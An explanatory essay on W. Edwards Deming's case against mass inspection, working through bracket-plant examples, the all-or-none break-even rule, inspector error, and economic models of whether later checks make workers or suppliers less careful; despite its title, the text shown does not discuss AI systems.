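# Deming's case against mass inspection, and what it suggests for AI systems checked by people

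## What is mass inspection, and what did Deming say against it?

Mass inspection means examining finished goods in bulk to separate the good ones from the bad. For many years it was the usual way to control quality in manufacturing. Its best-known critic was W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality methods in Japan after the Second World War. He argued that a factory that relies on inspectors at the end of the line pays both to make defects and to find them, still ships some of them, and goes on making the same ones.

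In a plant that makes steel brackets, one worker cuts the blanks, another drills them, and a third paints them. Staff in an inspection department then check the holes with a gauge and look over the paint. Good brackets go into boxes. Some of the failures go back for *rework*, which means repair until they pass. For example, a worker can strip a smeared bracket and paint it again. A bracket with its hole in the wrong place is scrap. Cutting, drilling and painting are *upstream* of the inspectors, meaning earlier in the sequence of work. Packing, shipping and the customer are *downstream*.

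*Inspection* is comparing an item with what it ought to be, then passing or failing it. In *100 percent inspection*, staff examine every item. The aim, according to the consultancy Velaction's glossary entry *100% Inspection*, is to ship no bad products. *Acceptance sampling* is cheaper. Inspectors draw a random sample from a lot, say 50 brackets out of 2,000, and count the bad ones. If the count is within a limit they set beforehand, they accept the whole lot. If not, they reject it or inspect every remaining item. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed this method at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system.

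*Statistical control* describes a process, not the goods it produces. All processes vary, and no drill puts every hole in exactly the same place. When the variation is stable, so that past results are a fair guide to future ones, the process is in statistical control. ISPE's *The Role of Process Capability in Monitoring Product Quality* (2017), a paper from a society of pharmaceutical engineers, describes the condition as one with "no detectable patterns or trends". A process in control can still produce defective goods because, as the software vendor SPC for Excel (2020) points out, its variation does not depend on what the customer ordered. A drill in statistical control can misplace 3 percent of its holes month after month, and the rate will stay at about 3 percent until somebody changes the drilling, regardless of how many inspectors check the holes.

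### Deming's career

Deming (1900–1993) trained in mathematics and physics, earned a doctorate at Yale and became known for his work on sampling. The Census Bureau first used his techniques in the 1940 census. He learned how to apply statistics to manufacturing from Walter Shewhart, a Bell Laboratories physicist who invented the control chart, a graph that shows when a process has changed. During World War II, Deming worked with Dodge and others on the American War Standards for quality control and taught the methods to people in war production.

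In 1950 he took the same teaching to Japan. He ran an eight-day course for 220 technicians in Tokyo in July and a similar one at Kyushu University in August. He also gave a lecture to executives, which is the one people remember. John Hunter, a management writer who blogs for the institute that Deming founded, repeats an estimate in *Speech by Dr. Deming to Japanese Business Leaders in 1950* that the men in the room represented about 75 percent of Japan's industrial capital. The only known English text of the lecture is an informal translation of a Japanese transcript, so its wording may not be exactly what Deming said.

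Most Americans heard of him thirty years later. In the summer of 1980 NBC broadcast *If Japan Can... Why Can't We?*, a documentary on Japanese industry. University of Texas at Arlington's *Deming's 14 Points* quotes Deming as saying that his phone "rang off the hook". That August the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, seated him on a panel about Japanese and American product quality. The participants were worried, as GAO's *Proceedings of a Roundtable Discussion on Product Quality* (1981) shows, but they did not agree that American goods had got worse. Dale Cunningham, the head of quality at Texas Instruments, thought they were probably better in most industries than ten years before. He said the trouble was that the competition had improved.

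In the spring of 1983 Deming gave his sixth seminar of the year to about 250 executives and engineers, who had paid $795 each, according to a journalist's account published by the Alicia Patterson Foundation. The seminar textbook, *Quality, Productivity, and Competitive Position* (1982), became *Out of the Crisis* in 1986. Most of what people quote from Deming on inspection comes from the 1986 book.

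### The third point

*Out of the Crisis* centres on a list of 14 points for managers. The third, as given in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, begins: "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." Managers are to remove the need for inspection "on a mass basis" by "building quality into the product in ...".

Deming told factories to stop depending on inspection. A factory depends on inspection when the quality of what it ships would collapse without inspectors. His instruction leaves open how much checking a factory should do once it no longer depends on it. The University of Oslo's *W. E. Deming's 14 Key Principles* gives a variant with the same emphasis, in which Deming objects to mass inspection "as the way of life to achieve quality". He returned to dependence in his last book, *The New Economics* (1993). Hunter's Curious Cat page, *Cease Dependence on Inspection*,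 quotes him on two ways to meet a specification. One is to sort the bad from the good, and he called dependence on this "hazardous and costly". The other is to work on the process until its output varies less around the intended value.

In 1950, Deming presented reduced inspection as a result of better quality. *Deming's 1950 Lecture to Japanese Management* lists seven results of statistical methods, and the sixth is "Quality is improved, so inspections may be reduced." He spent far more of the lecture on market research than on inspection, but he did recommend inspecting raw materials, and samples at several stages from design to after-sales service. In *Statistical Techniques and International Trade* (1953), he defined the statistical control of quality as the use of statistical principles "in all stages of production". Such a scheme can include an inspector at the last stage, but Deming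 rejected schemes that consisted of little else.

Paraphrases tend to drop Deming's qualifications. Elsmar Cove's *Deming's 14 points* says that a factory that reduces variation has no need to inspect its goods for defects, "because there won't be any". Deming did not promise that, and he accepted that some products call for the inspection of every item. A 1987 *Inc.* magazine article, reprinted in part in Lean Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), is more accurate. It reports that Deming would say 100 percent inspection often makes no more sense than a shopper opening every package in the supermarket before buying. The comparison may be the magazine's own, but the article keeps his condition that mass inspection is likely to be a waste *if* the production system is good enough. Lean Blog adds that Toyota, usually held up as the model of built-in quality, still inspects its finished cars because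 its process is not perfect and it would rather catch a defect than pass it on.

### Too late, ineffective, costly

Deming summarized his case against mass inspection in one line of *Out of the Crisis* (page 26 of the second edition, according to the Deming Institute): "Inspection to improve quality is too late, ineffective, costly." These are three separate objections, and some are stronger than others.

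Deming's first and simplest argument is that inspection comes too late to change the product. When an inspector picks up a bracket, the hole is already in place, and inspecting the bracket won't move it. "The quality, good or bad, is already in the product," Deming wrote. Hunter's *Inspection is too late* places this passage on page 29, presumably of a different edition. Deming then quoted Dodge: "You can not inspect quality into a product."

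People often credit that saying to Deming, which amuses Hunter, because Deming was careful to credit Dodge and did so again some two hundred pages later, when he repeated the thought. Dodge's reputation rests on sampling plans that told inspectors how many items to check, so he was not opposed to inspection. But in *Sampling Inspection Tables* (1944), he and Romig wrote that a factory achieves quality control most efficiently "by getting at causes", and not by the inspection operation itself (p. 41, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Harold F. Dodge*).

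The saying has since been used in ways neither man would have liked. The quotation site Quotewise attributes it to Deming, as part of a longer remark, without giving a source. *The Inspection Paradox* (2020), published in Inspectioneering, a trade journal for oil and gas equipment inspectors, complains that stingy project managers recite the proverb when they want to cut staff. This reverses the argument, because a manager who dismisses the inspectors without changing the process will ship more defects.

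Even if inspection comes too late to improve the goods a factory makes, it still improves the goods the factory ships, which are the only ones customers see. Suppose the bracket plant makes 10,000 brackets, 3 percent of them defective, and its inspectors have a *catch rate* of 80 percent, meaning that they find 80 of every 100 bad ones. (Their *miss rate* is the other 20 percent.) They remove 240 of the 300 bad brackets, so the defect rate among the brackets shipped falls from 3 percent to about 0.6 percent, which customers will notice.

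So Deming's statement that inspection "does not improve the quality" is true of the process but, taken literally, not of the shipment. He could fairly say that the plant improved the shipment by throwing work away. A process with a true defect rate of 0.6 percent and no inspectors would also have shipped 60 bad brackets, but it would have made 240 fewer of them.

Those 60 brackets illustrate Deming's second objection. His sentence about improving quality continues "nor guarantee quality", which refers to inspectors' own mistakes. People who look at thousands of nearly identical objects miss things. A second inspector may help less than one would hope, since each can rely on the other to be careful. In *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, an engineer's commentary, Baudin (2012) takes human error and this divided responsibility to be Deming's reasons for calling mass inspection "ineffective".

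Baudin also points out that Deming, at least in *Out of the Crisis*, drew no line between inspection by people and testing by machines. Makers of integrated circuits run every finished chip through automatic test equipment, which, if properly calibrated, gives the same result on the same chip every time. This removes fatigue as a source of error, but somebody may still have programmed the wrong test. The charge of ineffectiveness is therefore much weaker against calibrated equipment than against human inspectors, although the other two charges apply to both.

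The third charge is cost, of which the inspectors' wages are often the smaller part. The plant has also paid for the steel, paint and labour in 240 brackets that it could not sell as they were, and for rework on those it could save. The 60 that got past inspection will bring complaints. Weigel, in a lecture at MIT, counts scrap, rework and service calls among the direct measures of what poor quality costs. Fred Haynes, a Commerce Department official on the GAO panel, said in-process quality control in Japan ensured that "you don't add value to the product when it's no good". He said of American practice, "We don't do that yet." In the bracket plant, the first check comes after the last operation, so the painter paints brackets that the driller ruined an hour before.

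Curious Cat reports that Deming used to say "you burn the toast, I'll scrape", but doesn't say where he wrote it, so it is best treated as an anecdote. The saying illustrates how odd it is to pay one person to undo another's work. Admirers were already optimistic about avoiding this in December 1980, when The Christian Science Monitor's *The way to break the bottleneck in US productivity* imagined a company in which every person and machine performed properly the first time, so that the money for inspection could go into productive work. The article left out the cost of preventing defects, which for some products nobody knows how to do. Deming knew this and worked out a rule for when inspection is cheaper.

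Deming objected that the plant has to pay this cost again every week, because sorting removes bad brackets from the shipment but leaves the drill as it was. He thought that taking a bad bracket back to the driller and asking for more care usually made matters worse. Hunter, in *Some New Principles of Management*, quotes the first principle of a speech Deming gave in Tokyo in 1978, that it is "demoralizing and costly" to show a worker a defect when the work is in statistical control with respect to its cause. If a stable 3 percent of holes are misplaced, the errors come from the worn jig, the uneven steel or the pace of the line, which the driller can't change. Deming estimated that 94 percent of troubles belong to the system, and so to management, and that 6 percent have special causes, a figure the Deming Institute cites to *Out of the Crisis*. He based this on experience, not a count, so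 the figure is less precise than it looks.

Hunter opposes sorting as firmly as Deming does, but he thinks inspection is useful for collecting data that show whether a process has gone wrong or an attempted improvement has worked. Sidney Rubinstein, a consultant on the GAO panel, said Toyota traced its warranty losses each year to about 2,000 causes. About 200 of them accounted for half the losses, and Toyota gave those to its engineers, much as General Motors, Ford or Chrysler would have. It gave the other 1,800 to problem-solving groups across its manufacturing organisation. The American firms sent such causes to engineers too, who got to them when they had time and often left them for the next design. Rubinstein advocated problem-solving groups and gave no figures for what they achieved. A warranty claim is a very late form of inspection, done by the customer, but by his account Toyota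 used even these claims to change how it built the next car.

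## Does a later check make the people before it less careful?

Deming's objections would hold even if everyone in the bracket plant worked just as hard with inspectors as without them. Some critics of inspection go further and say that people work less hard when they know somebody will check. On this view, workers leave some of their mistakes for the inspectors to find, so having inspectors creates part of the inspectors' work.

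A later check could make three people in the plant less careful. The driller might take less care because an inspector will gauge the hole. The inspector might take less care because a second inspector will gauge it again. The manager might put off replacing the worn jig because the inspectors keep misplaced holes from reaching customers, who would otherwise complain to him. Any of these could be true without the others, and Deming did not stress them equally.

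### What Deming claimed

Deming was most explicit about inspectors. In *Out of the Crisis* he wrote that 200 percent inspection, in which two people each examine every item, is less reliable than 100 percent inspection as factories usually carry it out. He reasoned that each inspector depends on the other to do the job, and that nobody is responsible when two people share responsibility. Baudin calls this "dilution of responsibility".

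Deming wrote in the same book that routine 100 percent inspection amounts to planning for defects, because it is an admission that the process cannot meet the specification. A manager who budgets for a sorting department has accepted the bad brackets in advance. That is close to saying that inspection lets him neglect the drill, though Deming emphasized what the manager has conceded more than what he can't see.

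Deming said much less about drillers. The closest he came is the joke about burnt toast that Curious Cat repeats, but the cook in it doesn't burn the toast *because* someone will scrape it. His view of where defects come from also suggests that careless drillers cause few of them. He attributed 94 percent of "most troubles and most possibilities for improvement" to the system and 6 percent to special causes, though he introduced these proportions only as "something like this". The Deming Institute places the estimate on page 270 of the Kindle second edition of *Out of the Crisis*. Special causes are those peculiar to an occasion, such as one bad batch of steel, so workers' carelessness can account for only part of the 6 percent.

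Readers tend to resist the figure. Change Academy's *Should we say it again?*, a post on a University of Kent blog, lists the usual protests, including that people must be the problem 40 percent of the time. Deming thought a plant could find the figure for any one operation. In *Statisticians Report to Management* (1972), a paper on the Deming Institute's site, he argued that simple charts show an operator when to adjust his work and when to leave it alone, and that the same data show managers how much of the defective material comes from causes "correctible only by management".

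### Zero Defects

American defence contractors worried far more about careless workers than Deming did. In the 1950s and 1960s, they and the government employed hundreds of thousands of people to inspect and monitor missiles and other weapons, each of which had a vast number of parts. The inspectors found so many faults that the products went through repeated rework, reinspection and retesting.

In 1961 the Martin Company's plant in Orlando, which built the Pershing missile for the Army, began a drive to cut defects to half the level its quality standard allowed. The next year the Army asked for a missile a month ahead of the contract date, and Martin delivered it with no discrepancies in the hardware or the paperwork. Its managers concluded that they had got perfect work because they had, for once, insisted on it. They built a programme called Zero Defects on that idea, with the stated aim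 of reversing the belief that a worker's mistakes don't matter because inspectors will catch them. The Defense Department began urging the programme on suppliers in 1964, and General Electric, ITT and the Army adopted it.

Martin claimed 54 percent fewer hardware defects over the first two years, and Sperry, another contractor, claimed the same reduction in one year. These are the companies' own figures, and the Defense Department, their customer, was promoting the programme. At General Electric's suggestion, the programme also came to include removing the causes of error, so some of the improvement may have come from better processes rather than more careful people. Enthusiasm faded in the early 1970s. Deming disliked the approach. Posters can't fix a worn jig, and the tenth of his 14 points tells managers to stop using slogans and targets that ask the workforce for zero defects.

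### How much carelessness would it take?

A final check leaves customers worse off only if it makes the people before it much more careless. Suppose the bracket plant ships 10,000 brackets and repairs every bad one its inspectors find. Suppose also that drillers who expect no inspection make 300 bad brackets, or 3 percent. Without inspectors, customers receive all 300. With inspectors, they receive only the bad brackets the inspectors miss. If the inspectors miss a fraction m of the bad brackets, customers are worse off only when the drillers' slackening multiplies the number of bad brackets by more than 1/m. At a miss rate of 0.2, the drillers would have to make more than five times as many bad brackets, which is more than 1,500, or 15 percent of output.

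Some processes already produce too many defects for the defect rate to rise fivefold. If a quarter of the brackets were defective to begin with, the rate could at most quadruple.

Suppose Martin's entire 54 percent reduction came from workers who stopped relying on inspectors. Then that reliance had multiplied defects by roughly 2.2, well short of five. Deming's own estimate makes a fivefold rise even harder to reach. If 94 percent of the 300 bad brackets come from the system, the drillers' own errors account for at most 18, and those would have to become 1,218, nearly 68 times as many, to bring the total to 1,500. Even if the sceptics on the Kent blog are right and people cause 40 percent of the trouble, the drillers' errors would have to grow elevenfold.

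That last calculation has a weakness. If having inspectors makes every driller slightly careless every day, the defect rate will be stable, and a control chart will show the carelessness as part of the system. Deming would presumably have counted it among the 94 percent and blamed the managers who set up the system.

The fivefold threshold also assumes that the inspectors look for every kind of defect, which they often can't do. If half of the defects are cracks that a hole gauge can't detect, the inspectors miss all of the cracks and 20 percent of the other defects, or 60 percent overall. The threshold then drops from 5 to about 1.7, and drillers who become less careful about every kind of defect could well cross it.

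Carelessness can cost the plant a good deal of money long before it leaves customers worse off than they would be with no inspection. If the drillers slacken until 9 percent of brackets are bad, the inspectors find 720 of the 900 bad ones for the plant to repair, and customers receive the other 180, which is still fewer than with no inspection. With careful drillers, the plant would have repaired only 240 brackets and customers would have received 60 bad ones. Careless drilling therefore strengthens Deming's complaint about cost more than his complaint about ineffectiveness.

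Suppose one inspector working alone misses a fraction m of bad brackets, and each of two inspectors misses a fraction n because they are less careful. If their misses are independent, a bad bracket gets past both with probability n². Two inspectors therefore let more bad brackets through than one only if n is greater than the square root of m. If m is 0.2, the square root is about 0.45, so each inspector's catch rate would have to fall from 80 percent to below about 55 percent.

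Independence means that the second inspector is no more likely to miss a bracket because the first one missed it. That assumption is optimistic, since both inspectors will tend to miss a hole that is only slightly out of place. The table shows how many of 300 bad brackets get past two inspectors, first if their misses are independent and then if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. One inspector who catches 80 percent lets 60 through.

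| Each inspector's catch rate | Missed by both, independent | Missed by both, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 36 |
| 70% | 27 | 59 |
| 60% | 48 | 84 |
| 50% | 75 | 113 |

With correlated misses, two inspectors become worse than one when both their catch rates drop from 80 percent to a little over 69, which is a much more ordinary lapse. If the two always miss the same brackets, any slackening by both makes the pair worse than one careful inspector. But if only the first relaxes and the second still catches 80 percent of whatever arrives, the pair can't do worse than the second would alone. So Deming's claim is possible, but only if, as he said, *each* inspector relies on the other.

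For the manager, the fivefold threshold applies over years. If inspectors catch 80 percent of bad brackets, he can ship about 0.6 percent bad from a drill that keeps misplacing 3 percent of its holes. Customers are worse off only if their complaints would otherwise have forced him to get the drill itself below 0.6 percent. A new jig, better steel and a few years of attention could plausibly make a drill five times better, whereas drillers are unlikely to get five times worse because someone is checking. Of the three charges, the one against managers is therefore the most likely to outweigh the benefit of inspection to customers. Whether inspection hides a bad process also depends on whether the manager reads the inspectors' counts. If he reads them every week, he knows more about the drill than he would by waiting for complaints.

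### Who pays for a defect?

So far the drillers' care has been an assumption. Economists try to derive it from what a worker or supplier stands to lose. Lu, Van Mieghem and Savaskan (2006), in *Incentives for Quality through Endogenous Routing*, studied who should redo a job that fails inspection. Their example was Memphis Auto Auction, a used-vehicle wholesaler where two teams clean cars side by side. When a car fails inspection, it goes to the other team, which fixes it and collects the payment for that car. Most firms instead send a failed job back to whoever did it, or to a repair crew.

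In their model, a worker chooses how long to spend on the first attempt. More time makes a good result more likely, with diminishing returns. The inspector catches a bad job with a known probability and never rejects a good one. The worker gets a fixed payment for each job that passes.

Suppose a driller has to repair any bad bracket that inspection catches. He is eventually paid for the bracket either way, so he can only try to spend less total time on it. If a repair takes five minutes and inspection catches 80 percent of defects, each defect takes an average of 240 seconds of his time. An extra second of care then saves him time as long as it lowers the chance of a defect by more than 1 in 240. At a catch rate of 40 percent, a defect takes only 120 seconds on average, so he stops taking care sooner. With no inspection, he spends as little time as he can on each bracket. Better inspection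 makes this driller more careful, the opposite of what the critics fear.

A worker who has to repair his own defects still takes less care than the firm would like, because he counts his own repair time and ignores what a defect costs the firm and its customers. Lu and colleagues prove that sending work back to its maker never produces the level of care the firm would choose if it could dictate it. The shortfall is small when repairs are slow and grows as they get quicker.

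If the bracket goes to someone else, the driller loses the whole payment. Suppose that payment is worth ten minutes of his time. At a catch rate of 80 percent, an extra second of care is worth taking if it lowers the chance of a defect by more than 1 in 480. When workers have time to spare, the firm can get exactly the care it wants by setting the right payment. When they are busy all day, Lu and colleagues find that workers take the most care if they repair each other's defects. Repairs are quick and well paid, so each worker does better by sending few of them to the other. Two workers can defeat the scheme by agreeing to go easy on each other. The scheme is also not always the most profitable, since careful work is slow, and a busy firm with high margins may earn more by sending bad work back to its maker.

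The model cannot represent the driller whom Zero Defects was meant to reform, who would work carefully for the customer's sake if nobody checked and relaxes because somebody does. Lu's workers care only about pay and effort, so without a check they have no reason to be careful. Another result in the paper is that a firm able to dictate both the worker's care and the inspector's precision would want less care from the worker as inspection improved, provided that a defect costs more in a customer's hands than in the plant. Some easing off ahead of a good inspector is therefore efficient, and it is a fault only when it goes further than the saving justifies.

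The same problem arises between companies when a buyer checks a supplier's work. *Quality at the Source or at the End?*, by Nikoofal and Gümüş, compares a buyer that pays according to the inspected quality of a component with one that pays according to an audit of what the supplier did to prevent defects. In both cases the buyer may skip the check, but then it has to pay anyway.

Some invented numbers show how their inspection game works. A buyer withholds $100 when its inspectors fail a component, and they catch 80 percent of the bad ones. A careful supplier's components are bad 2 percent of the time, and a careless supplier's 10 percent. Carelessness therefore costs a supplier who expects inspection $6.40 per component (80 percent of 8 percent of $100). Each inspection saves the buyer an average of $1.60 in withheld payments if the supplier is careful and $8 if it is careless. If an inspection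 costs less than $1.60, the buyer always inspects, and the supplier always takes care as long as care costs less than $6.40. If an inspection costs more than $8, the buyer never inspects and the supplier never takes care.

Between those prices, neither side can stick to one choice. If the supplier were always careful, inspection would waste money and the buyer would stop, which would leave the supplier no reason to be careful. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably. If an inspection costs $4 and care costs $3.20, the buyer inspects half the time and the supplier takes care about five times in eight.

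Audits can never produce a stable arrangement in which the buyer always checks and the supplier always takes care. An audit shows only whether the supplier made the effort, so a buyer who is already sure that it did gains nothing by checking, and once the buyer stops, the supplier has no reason to keep taking care. Inspection can produce this arrangement, because a buyer who inspects components still finds the few bad ones that a careful supplier makes. Even so, Nikoofal and Gümüş conclude that paying for actions is the better contract when production and prevention are expensive, and that paying for output is better when inspection is expensive. When audits and inspections are both inaccurate, a buyer may need to combine them to get any effort at all.

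In one example of what can go wrong, Mattel recalled toys in 2007 and found that some of its contract manufacturers had deliberately skipped the paint tests it required. Afterwards, Mattel paid vendors only if they bought from certified suppliers it had audited in advance.

Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quality management in supply chain*, model a manufacturer that can replace its own inspectors with cameras and software that judge images of each part. A more accurate system costs more, and the manufacturer chooses an accuracy proportional to the share of defects that the supplier's inspectors let through. It therefore buys a less accurate system when those inspectors catch a larger share. The model can't show that suppliers become careless when their customers inspect more accurately, because the supplier's defect rate is fixed.

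This can hurt customers. Suppose a manufacturer would buy a system that catches 90 percent of defects if its supplier caught almost none. Of every 100 defects, 10 would reach customers. If the supplier's inspectors start to catch half, then under the formula the manufacturer buys a system that catches only 45 percent. Fifty defects now reach the system, which misses 27 or 28 of them, so customers receive nearly three times as many bad parts because the supplier's inspection improved. If the supplier went on to catch 95 percent, the number would fall to about 5. The example assumes that the manufacturer keeps using a camera system, though Pei and colleagues find that it may prefer not to have one when the supplier is middling. Two checks are worse than one here, as Deming said they could be, because the manufacturer saved money on its system, not because anyone was lazy or inattentive.

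### When a check raises care

Defenders of inspection can reply that people take more care when a defect comes back to them. The models support this as long as the plant can trace a bad bracket to its maker. If the drillers all drop their brackets into one bin, an inspector who finds a misplaced hole can't tell who drilled it, so each driller has as little reason for care as if nobody had looked. Tracing works between firms too. Nikoofal and Gümüş describe how Volvo, after a fuel pump recall, began testing its suppliers' products and giving more business to suppliers with good scores. Pei and colleagues cite Dong and others (2016) as finding that, in outsourced production, inspection reduces the cost of keeping a supplier's interests in line with the buyer's.

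The economist Edward Lazear (2000) studied a firm that began to pay by the piece and sent faulty work back to the person who had done it. Quality did not fall, even though piece rates give people a reason to rush. Lazear explained that workers had good reason to get a job right the first time, because redoing it cost them. Lu and colleagues cite the case but argue that the workers would still have taken less than ideal care.

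Deming would have answered that tracing helps only with defects the worker can prevent. In the models, a driller can improve quality by taking a few more seconds of care. But if the jig makes the holes wander, charging him for bad brackets will cut his pay without fixing the holes, and may teach him to hide the brackets. Whether anyone learns from a traced defect therefore depends on the share of defects that workers control, which Deming wanted plants to measure before they blamed anybody.

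In laboratory experiments, people who share a monitoring task with a partner often check less than people who do it alone, an effect known as social loafing. Most of these experiments are short and pair people who do the same job, so they are better evidence about a second inspector than about a driller whose work is inspected later.

There is very little factory data on whether a later check makes workers less careful. To test this, a plant could run the same line for some weeks with final inspection and some weeks without it, tell the drillers which it was, and count the bad brackets before anyone sorted them. Deming's remark about 200 percent inspection rests on his experience of factories, and the three models derive behaviour from assumed costs. The Zero Defects figures come closest to a factory test, but they compare workers before and after a campaign rather than with and without later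 inspection.

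## When does inspection pay, and when is it the only way?

A factory has to decide if a later check is worth paying for, whether or not it makes people careless. Deming treated this decision as arithmetic, though his third point can sound as if it settles the matter. Chapter 15 of *Out of the Crisis* gives a rule for choosing between inspecting everything and inspecting nothing, and in several of his examples the answer is to inspect everything.

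### The all-or-none rule

Suppose a company buys brackets and bolts each one into a machine. A share p of the brackets is bad. The company can gauge every bracket on arrival, at a cost of k1 each, or it can send them all to the assembly line and repair the machines that fail. Taking apart, repairing, reassembling and retesting a machine with a bad bracket costs k2.

In the simplest case, Deming assumes the following:

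1. The company is deciding about one kind of part.
2. It tests every finished machine before shipping it.
3. A bad bracket always makes the machine fail that test, and a good one never does.
4. The supplier provides spare brackets to replace the bad ones.
5. The supplier's process is in statistical control, so p is stable and every bracket is equally likely to be bad.

The third assumption also defines a defective part as one that would not work in the machine. If a bracket fails the gauge but would work in the machine, the company should check its gauge.

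Inspecting costs a company k1 for every bracket, while not inspecting costs it k2 for each bad one, or p × k2 per bracket on average. Either way the company must find a good spare for every bad bracket, so that cost doesn't affect the comparison. Inspection is therefore cheaper when p × k2 is greater than k1, that is, when p is greater than k1/k2, the *break-even defect rate*.

If gauging a bracket costs $0.50 and a repair costs $50, inspection breaks even when 1 percent of brackets are bad. When 0.2 percent are bad, repairs average $0.10 per bracket, and inspection costs five times as much. When 3 percent are bad, repairs average $1.50 per bracket, and inspection costs a third as much.

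The rule is all-or-none because each bracket presents the same choice, so if it pays to gauge one, it pays to gauge the next. Deming gives the example of a company that bought aluminium blanks for computer discs and examined 65 from each lot of 1,000. About 2.5 percent of the blanks had visible flaws. Examining a blank cost 7 cents and a flawed one wasted $11 of later work, so examining them all would pay if more than roughly 0.6 percent were flawed. He put the company's losses at 40 cents a blank if it examined none, 39 cents under its sampling plan and 20 cents if it examined every blank.

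Companies also inspect when it doesn't pay. A television manufacturer tested every integrated circuit it bought, and the engineer in charge told Deming that he therefore didn't need statistical quality control. Each test cost 30 cents and replacing a bad circuit later cost about $30, so testing would break even if 1 percent of the circuits were bad. The tests found one or two bad circuits in 10,000, about a seventieth of that rate. Deming calculated that the tests wasted 29.6 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits, which was almost a tenth of what the set cost to make.

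SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) shows how to try the rule with playing cards. Fifteen cards are the parts and clubs are defective, so p is about a quarter. If checking a card costs $1 and a missed club costs $10, checking all the cards costs about $20 on average and checking none costs about $42. If a check costs $2 and a missed club costs $5, the break-even rate is 40 percent, and checking all the cards costs about $40, compared with $29 for checking none.

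Near the break-even rate, inspecting everything costs about the same as inspecting nothing. In another of Deming's examples, a car maker paid $20 to test each engine before installing it, and $960 more to deal with a bad engine afterwards. Testing broke even at a failure rate of 1 in 48, or 2.08 percent. At a failure rate of 2 percent, testing cost 80 cents more per engine than not testing, but Deming advised the company to keep testing while it tried to improve the engines. He preferred full inspection in close cases because it gathers information fastest.

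### Inspectors who miss things

The calculation so far assumes that inspectors catch every bad bracket. If they catch only a share d, the remaining 1 − d still reach the line and cost k2 each. Inspection then costs k1 + p(1 − d)k2 per bracket, compared with p × k2 without inspection. The two costs are equal at a defect rate of k1/(d × k2), so a catch rate of 80 percent raises the break-even defect rate from 1 percent to 1.25 percent.

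| Share of bad brackets | No inspection | Inspectors catch all | Inspectors catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.52 |
| 1.1% | $0.55 | $0.50 | $0.61 |
| 3% | $1.50 | $0.50 | $0.80 |

Catching 80 percent of defects instead of all of them changes the decision to inspect only when the defect rate is between 1 and 1.25 percent. It matters much more when deciding whether to add a second inspector. If 3 percent of brackets are bad, the first inspector leaves 0.6 percent, well below the break-even rate of 1.25 percent, so a second check costs more than it saves even if neither inspector relies on the other. A second check would pay only if more than 6.25 percent of the brackets were bad before the first inspection.

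Inspectors also reject good parts, a loss Deming counted when he compared cheap tests with accurate ones. If inspectors throw away one in every hundred good brackets, at $10 each, the break-even rate rises again, to about 1.5 percent.

In one of Deming's own examples, whether inspection saves money depends on how many errors the checker misses. Checking a bank transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, so checking would break even at an error rate of 1 in 2,000. Clerks made at least one error in 1,000 transactions, so he concluded that the bank should check them all. But he also wrote that a checker may find only half of the errors, or two thirds at best. If the checker finds half, the break-even rate rises to 1 in 1,000, and checking saves nothing at the error rate he assumed. If the checker finds two thirds, checking saves about 8 cents a transaction.

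Deming's remedy was to have two people do the calculation separately, from a clean copy, and let a machine compare the results. He said it was the only satisfactory way he knew to verify critical work. An error then gets through only if both people make the same one. Because the work is done twice, the method suits calculations where an error would have serious consequences.

The formula requires a known catch rate. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production Systems* models both "predictable" inspectors, who have constant error rates, and "erratic" ones, whose performance varies at random. If an erratic inspector's catch rate averages 80 percent and doesn't depend on how many bad brackets arrive, the break-even rate is still 1.25 percent, because the expected savings from inspection are proportional to the catch rate. If the inspector does worst on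 the days when the most bad brackets arrive, inspection is worth less than the average suggests.

### When does a sample help?

Deming said that his rule excludes acceptance sampling. If a process is in statistical control, the number of bad parts in a sample has no correlation with the number in the rest of the lot. If a driller misplaces 3 percent of holes at random, about 3 percent of the holes in the rest of the lot will be misplaced, whatever the inspector found in the first 50. Deming thought a company might as well toss a coin to decide which lots to inspect, because that is cheaper than testing samples.

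Deming's example was a subassembly that cost $24 to test and $780 to replace if it turned out to be bad at final inspection. About 2 percent were bad, below the break-even rate of 3.1 percent, so the cheapest plan was no inspection, at an average of $15.60 each. He wrote that following Military Standard 105D, a widely used set of American sampling tables, would double the cost. He was right that it would cost more, but by his own formula it can't cost twice as much. Testing every unit would cost $24 each, about 50 percent more than testing none, and the cost of sampling falls somewhere between.

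The argument depends on p being stable. Suppose that half the lots contain 0.2 percent bad brackets and the other half 3 percent, in no particular order, perhaps because the supplier has two drills. The average is 1.6 percent, so a buyer who had to treat all lots alike would inspect everything, at $0.50 per bracket. If the lots were labeled, the buyer could inspect only the worse half and pay an average of $0.30 per bracket. Without labels, the buyer can sample each lot to estimate which kind it is, but the sample will sometimes be misleading.

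In a 1982 doctoral dissertation at New York University, Joyce Orsini produced simple rules for this situation, which Deming called a state of chaos. If k2 is less than ten times k1, the buyer doesn't inspect. If k2 is at least a thousand times k1, the buyer inspects everything. In between, the buyer tests 200 parts from each lot, accepts the rest if all 200 are good, and inspects the rest if any are bad. With lots of 1,000 brackets, and half the lots of each kind, this rule costs about $0.39 per bracket, against $0.50 for inspecting everything. If every lot came from a stable process with 1.6 percent bad, the same rule would cost about $0.51, slightly more than full inspection, because the sampling would occasionally let a lot through by chance.

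Deming recommended Orsini's rules only as a stopgap. Any plan that depends on samples makes the inspectors' workload unpredictable, and a production manager who is short of brackets will take them whether or not the inspectors have finished. But the case is still an exception to the all-or-none rule, and it matters most to a buyer who knows little about a supplier, because uncertainty about p has the same effect as variation in it. The first few samples from a new supplier are evidence about all of its later lots.

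What a sample shows about the rest of its lot depends on why lots differ. Deming took an example from the statistician I. D. Hill, in which 20 machines make the same part and one of them makes only bad ones. If the plant fills each lot with the same number of parts from every machine, every lot is exactly 5 percent bad. A sample with many bad parts then leaves fewer in the remainder, so a buyer who rejected lots because of bad samples would be rejecting the wrong ones.

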